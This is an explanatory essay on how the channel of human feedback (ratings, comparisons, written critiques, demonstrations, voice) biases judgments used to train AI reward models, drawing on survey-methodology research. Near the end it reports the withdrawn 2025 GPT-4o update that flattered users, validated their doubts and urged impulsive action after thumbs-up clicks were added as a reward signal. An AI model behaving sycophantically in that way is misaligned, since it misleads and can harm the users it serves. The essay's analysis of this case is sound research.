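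| Answer | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with family life | 62% | 44% |
| Very satisfied with social life | 43% | 29% |
| Gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination | 62% | 48% |
| Talk to neighbours at least a few times a week | 58% | 47% |
| Very unfavourable view of Hillary Clinton | 19% | 27% |
| Lacked money for food at some point in the past year | 20% | 28% |
| Volunteered in the past year | 61% | 58% |

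The average of 5.5 points somewhat overstates the effect. With 1,500 people in each group, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.5 points on a question that splits people evenly, and weighting the sample would raise that figure. For each question, Pew also used the larger of two gaps, the one for a commonly reported answer or the one for the answer that differed most between modes. The biggest gaps are far too large to be explained by either chance or Pew's way of choosing answers.

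Most of these gaps fit social desirability bias. Of the 21 questions with gaps of at least seven points, 16 were about things where people might want to seem happy, sociable, tolerant or polite. But although people interviewed by telephone said they were much more satisfied with their families, reported happiness was about the same in both modes. There was also no significant gap for volunteering, even though it is at least as respectable as talking to neighbours. Social desirability bias explains the pattern well in hindsight, but it would have been hard to predict which questions it would affect.

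Answers also seem to depend on who people think is listening. Among white respondents, 50% told a telephone interviewer that black people face a lot of discrimination, but only 37% said so on the web. The effect was reversed among black respondents, 71% of whom said so by telephone and 86% on the web. Pew suggests that some people moderate their views to keep the conversation comfortable. If so, the comfortable answer differs between groups, and no single correction would work for both.

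Such differences can hide a real problem. By telephone, 23% of non-white respondents and 21% of white respondents said they had gone without a doctor because of the cost. On the web, the figures were 40% and 22%. A researcher with only the telephone answers would have concluded that the two groups had similar access to doctors.

Random assignment didn't fully prevent selection effects, because not everyone took part. Among daily internet users, 36% of those who answered on the web said they were online constantly, compared with 28% of those who answered by telephone. But the web group also contained more people who had earlier reported heavy use of social media (40% compared with 30%). The gap between web and telephone was five points among both heavy and lighter users, so about three points of the overall eight-point gap probably came from differences in who answered.

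### When nobody is asking

However, *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys* (Dodou and de Winter, 2014) pooled earlier studies and found no difference in social desirability between the three kinds of survey.

This doesn't contradict the telephone experiments, since people fill in all three kinds of form without an interviewer. It is harder to reconcile with *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014), which also compared paper with computers. It combined 460 results from 125,672 people and found that the odds of admitting to sensitive behavior such as drug use were 1.19 times as high on a computer. If 10% of people admitted it on paper, about 11.7% would do so on a computer.

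The two meta-analyses measured different things. Dodou and de Winter compared scores on social desirability scales, questionnaires that detect people who claim unlikely virtues, such as never getting annoyed. Researchers disagree about what these scales measure, because some people who claim to be unusually good-natured really are. Gnambs and Kaspar compared admissions of particular acts, and the difference between computer and paper was larger for more sensitive acts, such as taking cocaine, than for smoking or drinking. People may have more reason to treat a screen differently from paper when describing a crime than when describing their temper.

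Whether other people were present mattered more than how sensitive the question was. Gnambs and Kaspar estimated that the odds of an admission were 1.61 times as high on a computer as on paper when people answered alone, but only 1.18 times as high when others were taking the survey nearby. A computer offers little privacy when a neighbour can see the screen. If 10% of people made an admission on paper, about 15% would do so on a computer when alone and about 12% when in a group.

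A questionnaire's purpose can also affect answers more than its medium. In *Socially desirable responding in computerized questionnaires* (2002), the purpose affected how favourably people presented themselves, but whether they used a computer or paper had no significant effect. *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires* varied both anonymity and medium. People who answered anonymously on the web scored lowest on social desirability, and those who gave their names on paper scored highest.

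This suggests that how many people will see an answer, and what they might do with it, matter more than the device used to give it. Small differences between devices could still matter when estimating how many people use a rare drug, but they would rarely change which of two chatbot answers raters prefer.

### Who reads an annotator's work

An annotator judging chatbot answers on a screen has no interviewer to please, so the gaps Pew found with telephone interviews are a poor guide to how annotators would answer. But the annotator may have an employer who wrote the guidelines, knows who gave each judgment and decides who gets more work. Even annotators who work under an ID number may not feel anonymous. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research showing that the supposedly anonymous worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, could reveal workers' identities.

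Guidelines make it harder to say what counts as bias. If a developer wants annotators to apply a rule, such as marking down any answer that contains a medical error, an annotator who applies it against their own taste is doing the job properly. The same judgment is misleading if the developer wants to know which answer the annotator would rather receive. In many projects the developer wants some of both kinds of judgment, and can seldom tell from the data which kind an annotator gave.

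Bursztyn and colleagues describe people as trading off the discomfort of breaking a norm against the discomfort of misreporting. In a simple version, both grow with the square of the distance from the answer given. The best compromise is then

**answer given = (own score + a × expected score) ÷ (1 + a)**

where the expected score is what the person thinks the audience wants, and *a* is how much the audience matters relative to their own view.

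Suppose a pharmacist would give the readable statin answer a 6 and the dense one a 5, but thinks the employer expects a 3 for the readable answer, because it names a wrong drug, and a 5 for the dense one. If nobody is likely to check and *a* is 0.2, the readable answer gets 5.5 and still ranks above the dense one. If a supervisor reviews every judgment and *a* is 1, it gets 4.5 and ranks below. The dense answer gets a 5 both times because the pharmacist's own score matches the expected one. An audience therefore changes scores only when people disagree with what they think is expected, which is also when the developer would learn something new from their own opinion.

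The size of *a* could differ between channels. A click on the readable answer reveals little about the pharmacist who made it, but a written reason such as "I know it names a wrong drug, but I'd still rather read this one" shows a reviewer what the pharmacist was willing to overlook. Written feedback should therefore move further towards the guidelines than comparisons do, particularly when the reader can see who wrote it. A demonstration shows even more of the pharmacist's work, and they may add warnings to it that they would skip when talking to a friend.

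A supervisor could reduce this difference by checking clicks as strictly as written comments. If annotators lose pay whenever they disagree with an approved answer, their comparisons are no more private than their critiques, and both will probably shift towards what the employer seems to want.

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether people annotating AI responses gave their names, or expected someone to read their reasons, and measured how their feedback changed. The closest evidence is that PRISM participants mentioned fairness in their principles far more often than HelpSteer2 annotators did in their reasons. Fairness is a respectable thing to mention, so the audience may explain some of this difference, but there are other possible causes.

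Hiding annotators' names might make their feedback more candid but less accurate. Gnambs and Kaspar cite research in which anonymous people reported more undesirable behaviour but reported it less accurately, perhaps because they felt less accountable. Annotators who can't be identified also have less reason to read carefully. A strong promise of anonymity may backfire by suggesting that the question is dangerous.

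Survey researchers have tried to protect people's anonymity with chance instead of promises. In the *randomized response technique*, each person secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads and says "yes" if it lands tails. If 20 out of 100 people say "no", all 20 must have tossed heads. About 50 people would have tossed heads, so about 30 of them, or 60%, truthfully said "yes". However, Bursztyn and colleagues found that the technique's estimates are often poor when checked against records. In one set of experiments, over 79% of people said they fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous.

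The technique would also be awkward for training a reward model. A developer could use it to estimate how many annotators secretly prefer the readable answer, but coin flips determine half of the individual labels, and the developer can't tell which ones.

### When an AI asks the questions

An AI interviewer could offer the privacy of a form and still ask follow-up questions, but it is less clear whether people treat it as a form or as a listener.

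People may relax if they think no human is watching. Gnambs and Kaspar describe a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues in which people's answers in a computer interview depended on whether they believed a human was observing, not on whether one was. A developer who tells annotators that staff may read their conversations with an AI could lose much of the benefit, even if nobody ever reads them.

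People can be polite to machines. *Voice-Based AI Feedback in Higher Education* (Tamme, Schilling and Hantel, 2026) recounts a 1997 study in which people evaluated a computer more favourably when that computer asked about its own performance. If this still holds, people would rate a chatbot's answer more kindly when the chatbot asks "How was my answer?" than when a separate form does. The effect might be weaker now because people are much more used to computers, or stronger because chatbots converse far more like people.

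Much of the direct evidence on AI voice interviewers concerns whether they can conduct interviews at all. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper that reviews this evidence, and three of its four authors work at a company called VKL Research. In one field study, an AI successfully conducted a 123-question survey by voice, which took people about half an hour. Other studies found that AI interviewers could follow a questionnaire and ask again when an answer was unclear.

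Tirumala and colleagues also cite research finding that more conversational text chatbots led people to disclose more about themselves, but with slightly more social desirability bias. These results are compatible, since someone who warms to a chatbot may tell it more and also care more about seeming nice. A developer who measured only how much people wrote would notice the extra disclosure but not the bias.

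People also answer differently when they speak than when they write. According to Tamme and colleagues, one study found that spoken answers to follow-up questions were about three times as long as written ones but covered only 0.3 more themes on average, so most of the extra words must have elaborated or repeated the same themes. In a randomized experiment with 634 people, text interviews produced more varied answers and more admissions of undesirable behaviour than voice interviews. Other research that Tirumala and colleagues cite suggests that some people are more forthcoming by voice than on a web form.

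People talking to an interviewer are under pressure to reply, while someone recording a spoken answer to a written question can do so alone. A study that replaces a typed form with a talking AI changes both the medium and the audience, so it can't show which of them caused a difference in the answers.

Voice feedback can also introduce transcription errors. Tirumala and colleagues report an average word error rate of about 10.9% for real-time transcription. At that rate, a 73-word comment, the average length in the kitchen robot study, would contain about eight errors. If one of them changed "pravastatin" to another statin, a correct critique would become wrong. Transcribing the recording again later can reduce the errors, but the AI may already have asked a follow-up question about the wrong drug.

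A direct test of spoken against typed feedback would help. Tamme and colleagues submitted a proposal for a field study to a conference in October 2026, but it has no results on this question. In their pilot at the Technical University of Munich, an AI telephoned students about their course. The system worked, and the spoken feedback seemed to them richer than typical written comments, but they had not yet formally analysed it.

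Their planned main study would invite about 60 students on a communication course at MIT to a five- to seven-minute interview with the AI. The researchers would compare the interviews with published figures on written course evaluations, rather than with a group giving typed feedback. Students who chose to take a communication course may well talk more than average, so longer answers would be weak evidence of an effect of voice.

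Replacing the interviewer with an AI doesn't necessarily remove the human audience. Under the plan, students would speak to an AI, but their instructor would later rate how useful a sample of the feedback was. A student who knew that might be as careful about criticising the teaching as if the instructor had asked the questions.

### What people say they want and what they respond to

Everyone in the studies described so far knew they were answering a question. People also reveal something about their preferences when they click, reply or keep reading, often without thinking of it as feedback.

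*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared these signals on Twitter. The platform's algorithm ranked tweets largely by how likely each user was to engage with them, for example by liking or replying. The researchers collected the tweets the algorithm had chosen for about 800 users and the most recent tweets from accounts those users followed, then asked the users about both sets.

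The algorithm favoured emotional tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them. When the researchers ranked tweets by users' stated preferences instead, angry and partisan content became less common, but this ranking might have strengthened echo chambers by showing people fewer opposing views.

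Self-presentation could explain why people's stated preferences differ from their engagement. People may enjoy a political quarrel but tell a researcher they don't, because wanting to read insults sounds bad. In that case, their engagement would be a better guide to what they like than their answers, and asking them more privately should bring their answers into line with their engagement.

Another explanation is self-control. Someone may sincerely want to spend less time on political quarrels and still read every one that appears, just as a dieter may finish a bowl of crisps but ask the host not to put out another. Both the statement and the behaviour genuinely reflect what the person wants, but at different moments. Answering in private wouldn't close this gap, because the person isn't hiding anything.

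Attention may explain some of this without any conflict. An outrageous tweet attracts attention, and a user who replies that it is false has engaged with it without approving of it. An algorithm that counts replies as interest will show that user more tweets like it.

The gap may also come partly from the algorithm, which predicts engagement imperfectly and depends on how much weight a reply gets compared with a like. The audit therefore compared users' opinions with a platform's selection of tweets, which is weaker evidence of a mode effect than comparing people's judgments and clicks on the same tweets.

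Chatbot users can leave similarly mixed evidence, for instance by giving a thumbs-up to flattery after asking the chatbot to stop flattering them. Either the click or the request could mislead a developer. The user may have clicked on an impulse they regret, even with no audience to perform for, or may have thought about the request and still asked for an ideal they wouldn't enjoy living with. The weak link between PRISM participants' principles and their scores suggests that people also misjudge what they like.

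Asking the user again later would help in some cases. If they reread the flattering reply the next day and find it useless, the thumbs-up probably reflected a passing pleasure. If they still like it, but say so only when nobody else will see their answer, embarrassment becomes the more likely explanation for the request. A user who wants honest criticism while working but comfort after a bad day may have meant both the request and the thumbs-up.

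## How to measure a mode effect in a feedback pipeline

Suppose a developer has ratings from one project and comparisons from another, and the ratings favour accuracy more. The form of feedback may explain the difference, but so may differences in who took part or which chatbot answers they saw.

### What a comparison of two datasets mixes together

Tomova and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to explain this problem in surveys. A similar diagram for AI feedback has six arrows.

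| Arrow | Example |
|---|---|
| Person → evaluation | A pharmacist cares more about accuracy than a crowd worker does |
| Item → evaluation | One answer names a wrong drug |
| Evaluation → feedback | Someone who dislikes an answer gives it a low score |
| Channel → feedback | The wrong drug name counts for more in ratings than in comparisons |
| Person → channel | Pharmacists write the demonstrations |
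| Item → channel | The developer collects comparisons only for difficult questions |

Only the arrow from channel to feedback represents a mode effect. The two arrows pointing to the channel represent selection effects, which may also have influenced the human ratings and comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected from separate groups of workers.

Tomova and colleagues warn that the natural fixes, analysing each channel separately or including the channel as a variable, can create a new bias when people's characteristics influence which channel they use. Suppose 50 pharmacists and 50 other people review answers, and half of each group care strongly about accuracy. Everyone who is a pharmacist or cares strongly chooses to write critiques, and the remaining 25 people just pick the better answer. Among the critics, all of the non-pharmacists care strongly about accuracy but only half of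 the pharmacists do. A developer who looked only at critiques would conclude that pharmacists care less about accuracy than other people, although occupation and attitude are unrelated. This is called *collider bias* because, in a causal diagram, the arrows from occupation and attitude meet at the channel.

Changing channels over time causes a similar problem. If a developer collects ratings for one version of a chatbot and comparisons for the next, a mode effect can look like a change in what users want.

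### Random assignment

Randomly assigning people to channels prevents their characteristics from influencing which channel they use, and using the same items in every channel prevents the choice of channel from depending on the item. Any difference between the groups is then due to either a mode effect or chance.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compared text with speech by randomly assigning 106 people to read or hear pairs of chatbot answers and score each answer from 1 to 100. The 100 pairs had the same wording in both groups. Based on average scores from about nine people per answer, readers and listeners favoured the same answer in only 53 pairs. That is close to chance, but two groups of readers would also disagree on some pairs, so the disagreement can't all be due to speech. The experiment varied the medium and not the form of feedback, but the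 same design would work for ratings and critiques.

Random assignment can fail if people drop out. *Disentangling mode-specific selection and measurement bias in social surveys* (Buelens, van der Laan and colleagues, 2012) describes a Dutch crime survey that randomly assigned 8,800 people to four modes. The response rate was 61% face to face but 29% on the web, so the people who answered were no longer random groups. Demonstrations could have the same problem if people who dislike writing quit.

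Random assignment also can't show whether anyone contradicts themselves, since each person uses only one channel.

### Asking the same people again

In a *crossover* design, each person judges the same items through two channels, and half the people use the channels in the opposite order. The order matters because people tire, get better at the task and learn about the items. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) had every participant give 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, so practice could have improved the comparisons. Palan and colleagues avoided this problem by varying which of their two robot-training systems people used first.

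Carry-over from the first channel to the second is harder to deal with. People may remember their earlier judgments, and they may also learn something about the items. Someone who compares the two statin answers may notice that they disagree about pravastatin, look it up, and give the readable answer a lower rating later. A delay helps people forget their earlier judgments, but they may still remember that pravastatin is safe with grapefruit.

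Klausch, Schouten and Hox (2014), in *The use of within-subject experiments for estimating measurement effects in mixed-mode surveys*, point out a trade-off in choosing the delay. A longer gap gives people more time to forget, but also more time to change their minds. They recommend the longer gap if opinions are likely to stay stable, which seems reasonable for statins and less so for political questions. They also suggest a control group that uses the same mode both times. Applied to ratings and comparisons in both orders, this gives four groups:

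| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rating | Comparison |
| 2 | Comparison | Rating |
| 3 | Rating | Rating |
| 4 | Comparison | Comparison |

Suppose group 1 favours the accurate answer in 60% of its ratings and then in 45% of its comparisons. If group 3's ratings fall from 60% to 55% over the same period, about 5 points of group 1's 15-point drop come from the passage of time, which leaves a mode effect of about 10 points. This assumes that group 1 would have changed as much as group 3 if it had kept rating.

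The first sessions alone form a randomised experiment without carry-over. If ratings and comparisons differ more between groups in the first session than within people across sessions, carry-over has probably hidden part of the effect.

In a study by Buelens and colleagues, interviewers approached everyone again four to eight weeks after the first survey, mostly face to face, and repeated the main questions. The researchers used the new answers to adjust for differences between the people who had responded in each mode, and treated the remaining difference as the mode effect.

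A developer could use this *re-interview* design when annotators have already chosen their own channels. All the annotators would later compare the same 20 pairs of answers. If those who had written critiques favoured accuracy more in these comparisons than those who had given ratings, they probably care more about accuracy in general. The developer could then reweight the two groups until their comparisons matched, and check whether the original critiques still favoured accuracy more than the original ratings did. This works only if the new comparisons capture the relevant differences between the groups, and if the channel people used earlier didn't affect how they made the comparisons.

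Buelens and colleagues tested that last condition and found no significant effect of the first mode on answers in the second interview. But the test wasn't very sensitive, since reported crimes per 100 people ranged from 22 to 30 depending on the first mode, and even that difference wasn't significant (p = 0.087). Only 32% of the original sample answered both times, so the results may not apply to people who are hard to reach.

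### How much noise to expect

Repeating items within each channel measures the noise floor. A recent translation study shows why a mode effect can be smaller than the noise and still matter. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score Japanese translations from 0 to 100 while seeing one to four translations of the same text at once. Some translations appeared twice, so the researchers could measure how far each translator's two scores differed.

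| Translations on screen | Average score across ten systems | Average difference between repeated scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 79.7 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 76.9 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 8.4 |

Scores rose by 4 to 7 points when translators saw other versions alongside the one they were scoring. This is less than the difference between two scores the same person gave the same translation, but averaging removes most of that random variation and not the increase. The ranking hardly changed, though the one human translation moved from fifth place to third when three or four versions appeared together. All ten systems scored higher when shown with other versions, but they shared translators and texts, so the ten increases are not independent evidence.

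No translator scored the same text in two formats, which kept memory from carrying over but also means the study can't show how often people contradicted themselves across formats. Translators could look back at their earlier scores, so the true noise floor may be higher than measured.

Noise floors vary a lot between tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who saw the same comparison twice made the same choice only 68% of the time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and none of their repeat ratings differed by more than one point. This test is lenient because two ratings picked at random would be that close 52% of the time. A one-point change can also reverse a preference between two close answers.

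To separate noise from real disagreement, researchers can use a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

**corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of channel A × reliability of channel B)**

The *reliability* of a channel is the correlation between two rounds of feedback through it. Suppose critiques have a reliability of 0.60, ratings have a reliability of 0.70, and the two correlate at 0.45. The correlation corrected for noise is 0.45 ÷ √(0.60 × 0.70) = 0.69. This would be about 1 if the channels differed only because of noise, so 0.69 suggests that they measure partly different things.

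With 100 items, the 95% interval for the estimate runs from about 0.43 to 0.92, even if the reliabilities are exactly right. Memory can also distort the estimate in either direction. If people remember their first rating when they rate again, the channel looks too reliable, which lowers the corrected correlation and exaggerates the mode effect. If they remember their rating when they write a critique, the observed correlation rises, which hides the effect.

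Each channel needs its own reliability estimate, because random error can differ between modes. In surveys, Klausch, Hox and Schouten (2013, *Measurement effects of survey mode on the equivalence of attitudinal rating scale*) found less random error when people filled in a form themselves than when an interviewer asked the questions. A correlation between channels also won't detect a uniform shift, since it would be perfect even if critiques were exactly one point harsher than ratings on every item.

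Agreement rates need a similar correction. If people judge the same items twice, and their comparisons match 68% of the time while the preferences implied by their ratings match 80% of the time, these rates are 18 and 30 points above the 50% expected by chance. Without a mode effect, comparisons and ratings should agree √(18 × 30) ≈ 23 points above chance, or about 73% of the time, assuming that there are no ties and all items are equally hard.

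### Separating the channel from the quality

A low correlation between channels doesn't show what went wrong. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. For AI feedback, the traits could be accuracy and readability, and the methods could be ratings and critiques. Here is an example with invented numbers, where the diagonal shows reliabilities:

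| | Accuracy, rated | Readability, rated | Accuracy, critiqued | Readability, critiqued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy, rated** | 0.70 | | | |
| **Readability, rated** | 0.50 | 0.70 | | |
| **Accuracy, critiqued** | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 | |
| **Readability, critiqued** | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Judgments of the same quality correlate at 0.45 and 0.40 across the two channels, well above the 0.15 for judgments of different qualities. So the channels overlap in what they measure about accuracy, and also in what they measure about readability.

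Ratings of accuracy correlate more with ratings of readability (0.50) than with critiques of accuracy (0.45). In the critiques, accuracy and readability correlate at only 0.20. This suggests that rating itself pushes the two scores together, as would happen if raters didn't distinguish between the two qualities.

### A model with person, item and channel terms

A *mixed model* estimates all these influences together, treating the people and items as samples from larger populations. For ratings, or for other feedback on the same scale, it could have this form:

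**feedback = average + person + item + channel + (person × item) + (person × channel) + (item × channel) + random error**

The channel term is a uniform shift, and the item × channel term captures shifts that differ between items. The person × channel term captures differences such as one person being harsher in critiques and another in ratings, and the person × item term captures lasting differences in taste. A person may also judge a particular answer differently in one channel, and only repeated judgments can distinguish that from random error.

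Broukhim and colleagues fitted a model like this to the gap between the two scores in each pair. Hearing the answers instead of reading them didn't shift preferences significantly overall, but the shift varied between pairs, with a standard deviation of 13 points. This variation is better evidence of a mode effect than the 53% agreement, because the model allows for noise in individual scores. Answer length is one possible cause. In a related model, longer answers got higher scores in both groups, but length mattered about 40% more to readers than to listeners (p = 0.045).

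Chew and colleagues' statistical framework for labelling contains most of these terms. It accounts for difficult items, annotators' habits, passing circumstances, and each person's own stable interpretation of an item. The researchers tested it on an existing dataset in which four annotators had labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first. The annotators also explained their labels, and two months later they judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense.

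The results depended on what counted as an error. Items varied more than annotators when an error meant disagreeing with the consensus (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale), but annotators varied much more than items when it meant later rejecting one's own label (1.19 and 0.05). Some annotators were also consistently more willing to accept each other's explanations. Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, though four annotators are too few to show how much people vary in general.

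Their estimates imply that annotators disagreed with the consensus on about 6% of clear items and 35% of ambiguous ones. But the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the labels, so some of this gap comes from how they sorted the items.

The framework has no channel term. If everyone gives ratings, a distortion common to all ratings would look like a property of the items, and a distortion that affected only some people would look like their personal taste. More ratings wouldn't reveal either distortion, so a researcher has to collect feedback through a second channel and add the channel terms to the model.

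### A study of all four channels

No published study seems to have had the same people judge the same items through demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and free text. The closest is *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), in which 144 people gave four kinds of feedback in varying order, either on a simulated lunar landing or on image captions. Participants demonstrated the task, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose between two options, and marked the best part of a landing or the part of an image that justified its caption. Participants found the marking task the most demanding. The study measured effort, confidence and ease of use, but not whether each person's judgments agreed across the four kinds of feedback, and it did not collect written critiques as feedback.

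A study of AI answers could use 20 medical questions, each with one accurate but dense answer and one readable answer that contains an error. The errors should range from trivial to serious, so that some trade-offs are close. For each question, the researchers would estimate how strongly a person's feedback favours the accurate answer.

| Channel | What participants do | How researchers measure the preference |
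|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score each answer from 1 to 7, with other questions in between | Subtract one score from the other |
| Comparison | Choose the better answer | Record the choice |
| Language | Write a comment on each answer separately | Readers predict the writer's score from each comment, then subtract |
| Demonstration | Write their own reply in at most 60 words, using a fact sheet | Readers judge which answer has more similar priorities |

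Demonstrations are the hardest to put on this scale because, as Metz and colleagues note, they aren't responses to a particular output. The word limit makes writers choose between covering every statin and being easy to read. Without the limit, a good writer could do both and reveal nothing about the trade-off. The fact sheet makes it less likely that a readable but incomplete reply is due to a lack of knowledge.

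Readers shouldn't know what the writer did in the other channels. At least two should judge each text so that the researchers can measure disagreement. But readers may share a bias, such as treating any mention of an error as a sign of strong disapproval. To check for this, the researchers could ask some participants to write as if they had a particular preference, such as rejecting any answer with a factual error, and see whether readers identify that preference.

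Several studies assign preferences in this way. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) gave participants rules for how tasty different mushrooms were, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) had participants correct a robot according to preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Assigned preferences are good for testing how accurately people express a known view, but much less useful for testing whether a channel changes that view, because the experimenter supplied it.

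Another way to put the channels on a common scale is to train a reward model on each person's feedback. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) did this with demonstrations, then scored the robot movements that the learned reward selected. In Yang and colleagues' study of robot corrections, people rated the movements selected from their comparisons and from their language feedback. However, testing with ratings could favour models trained on ratings. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) reduced its reliance on any one test by also checking how well its models predicted new answers on a sliding scale. That test could still favour models trained on the same scale.

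A fairer test would try the model trained on each channel on new feedback from all four, which gives 16 results. If models trained on ratings predicted comparisons about as well as models trained on comparisons did, there would be little sign of a mode effect. Models for individual people need a lot of data, so this test would probably require more than 20 questions.

Four groups of 30 people could complete one channel every two weeks, in these orders:

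| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demonstration | Comparison | Language | Rating | Rating |
| 2 | Comparison | Rating | Demonstration | Language | Language |
| 3 | Rating | Language | Comparison | Demonstration | Demonstration |
| 4 | Language | Demonstration | Rating | Comparison | Comparison |

Across the groups, every channel directly follows every other channel exactly once in the first four sessions. The fifth session repeats the fourth, which gives each channel a noise floor measured over the same two-week gap. Only group 1 writes its demonstrations before seeing the prepared answers, so if its demonstrations differ from those of the other groups, the other groups may have borrowed from what they read.

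Suppose people agree with themselves 68% of the time within a channel and 60% of the time between two channels. If all the judgments were independent, this study would measure the eight-point gap with a standard error of about two points. The real error would be larger, because each person judges many items and each item has many judges.

Writing takes the most time. The study needs 3,000 demonstrations, or about 500 hours of work if each takes ten minutes, plus the critiques and the readers' time. A developer who uses only ratings and comparisons could run the four-group crossover instead. The study also doesn't have to ask everyone twice. *Adjusting measurement bias in sequential mixed mode surveys* proposes re-interviewing only some respondents and using their answers to adjust everyone else's.

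## How to combine channels, and what no adjustment can repair

Developers often combine channels before anyone has measured how they differ. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this may have happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and chooses how much weight to give each. The update added fresher data, changes to memory and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting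 sycophancy.

Adding a new signal can change a chatbot's behaviour even if the old signals stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs data get more than a quarter of the total weight, the flattering answer has the higher combined score and training rewards flattery.

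The case is a good warning about mixing signals, but it doesn't isolate a mode effect, because several things changed at once. The clicks came from ChatGPT's users, who may differ from the people whose feedback produced the primary signal, and who chose which answers to click on. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment.

The tests before release had a related weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on such clicks, so the test favoured it, much as the tests by Bansal and colleagues favoured the reward model trained on the same feedback format as the test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it.

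*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI and thinks that including thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI replies, in effect, that the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both could be right if developers used the clicks to find bad answers and relied on other feedback to decide what a good answer is.

### Preventing differences

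Survey organisations have dealt with mixed modes for decades. *Handling survey mode effects* (Silverwood, Wright and colleagues, 2025) lists four strategies: prevent mode effects through question design, avoid them by choosing who answers in which mode, adjust the answers afterwards, or keep the effects stable over time.

To prevent mode effects, the survey methodologist Don Dillman recommends a *unified* design, which keeps the wording and layout as similar as possible in every mode. The alternative is to use the best design for each mode, even if the questions then look different. In AI feedback, a unified design might give raters, critics and people making comparisons the same fact sheet, list of qualities and pair of answers. That should reduce differences in attention, but it also loses some of what makes each channel useful. For example, a critic who works through a fixed list may never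 mention a problem that the list's writer didn't foresee.

A unified design makes most sense when the developer wants to pool feedback from different channels. If each channel has its own job, it is probably better to design each one for that job.

According to De Leeuw, measurement generally improves when everyone switches mode for the same questions, as when an interviewer hands over the computer for questions about drug use, but it can suffer when different people answer the same question in different modes. By the same reasoning, a developer could have everyone write critiques about medical errors and everyone make comparisons about tone. Everyone would then judge each quality through the same channel, though the developer would still have to decide how much an error matters relative to tone.

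The second strategy, avoidance, can have side effects. Silverwood and colleagues describe calculations for choosing which groups in a Dutch health survey should get a face-to-face interview if they didn't respond on the web. A plan that ignored mode effects left those effects uneven between groups by 2.6 points on the researchers' measure. Cutting this to 1.0 made response rates much more uneven, raising their coefficient of variation from 0.116 to 0.207. The estimated share of people in good health barely changed, from 77.4% to 77.9%.

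### Translating answers into a reference channel

If a developer already has feedback from two channels, the most useful addition is an *overlap sample*, a set of items that the same people judge through both. The developer picks one channel as the standard, called the *reference channel*, and uses the overlap sample to estimate what answers from the other channel would have been in the reference channel.

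In *Mode Effect Analysis and Adjustment in a Split-Sample Mixed-Mode Web/CATI Survey*, Kolenikov and Kennedy compared ways of doing this with an American survey on religion and social life. They had no overlap sample, but the survey had randomly assigned some people to the telephone. They compared 93 of these people with 1,102 who answered on the web. Of 297 questions, 19 showed a significant difference between modes. Only four still did after they dropped questions with too few answers and allowed for differences in age, sex and other characteristics.

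They took the web as the reference because people have less reason to make themselves look good on a web form than in an interview. One method was *regression*, which estimates how much the telephone raises or lowers answers and subtracts that amount. This works well for numerical answers, such as how many close friends someone has, but subtracting 0.2 from an individual "yes" makes no sense.

For such answers, their other method, a form of *imputation*, assumes that each person has an underlying inclination and says "yes" when it is above zero. It draws a plausible inclination for each telephone respondent that fits the answer they gave, then subtracts the estimated effect of the telephone. A "yes" becomes a "no" if the drawn inclination was smaller than that effect. The true inclinations are unknown, so the researchers repeated the draw 20 times and combined the results.

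| Answered "yes" | Telephone | Telephone after regression | Telephone after imputation | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave time to help close family in the past year | 92.6% | 75.7% | 73.0% | 76.2% |
| Gave time to help neighbours in the past year | 59.8% | 37.2% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| Had a major financial crisis in the past five years | 14.2% | 30.7% | 30.6% | 34.9% |

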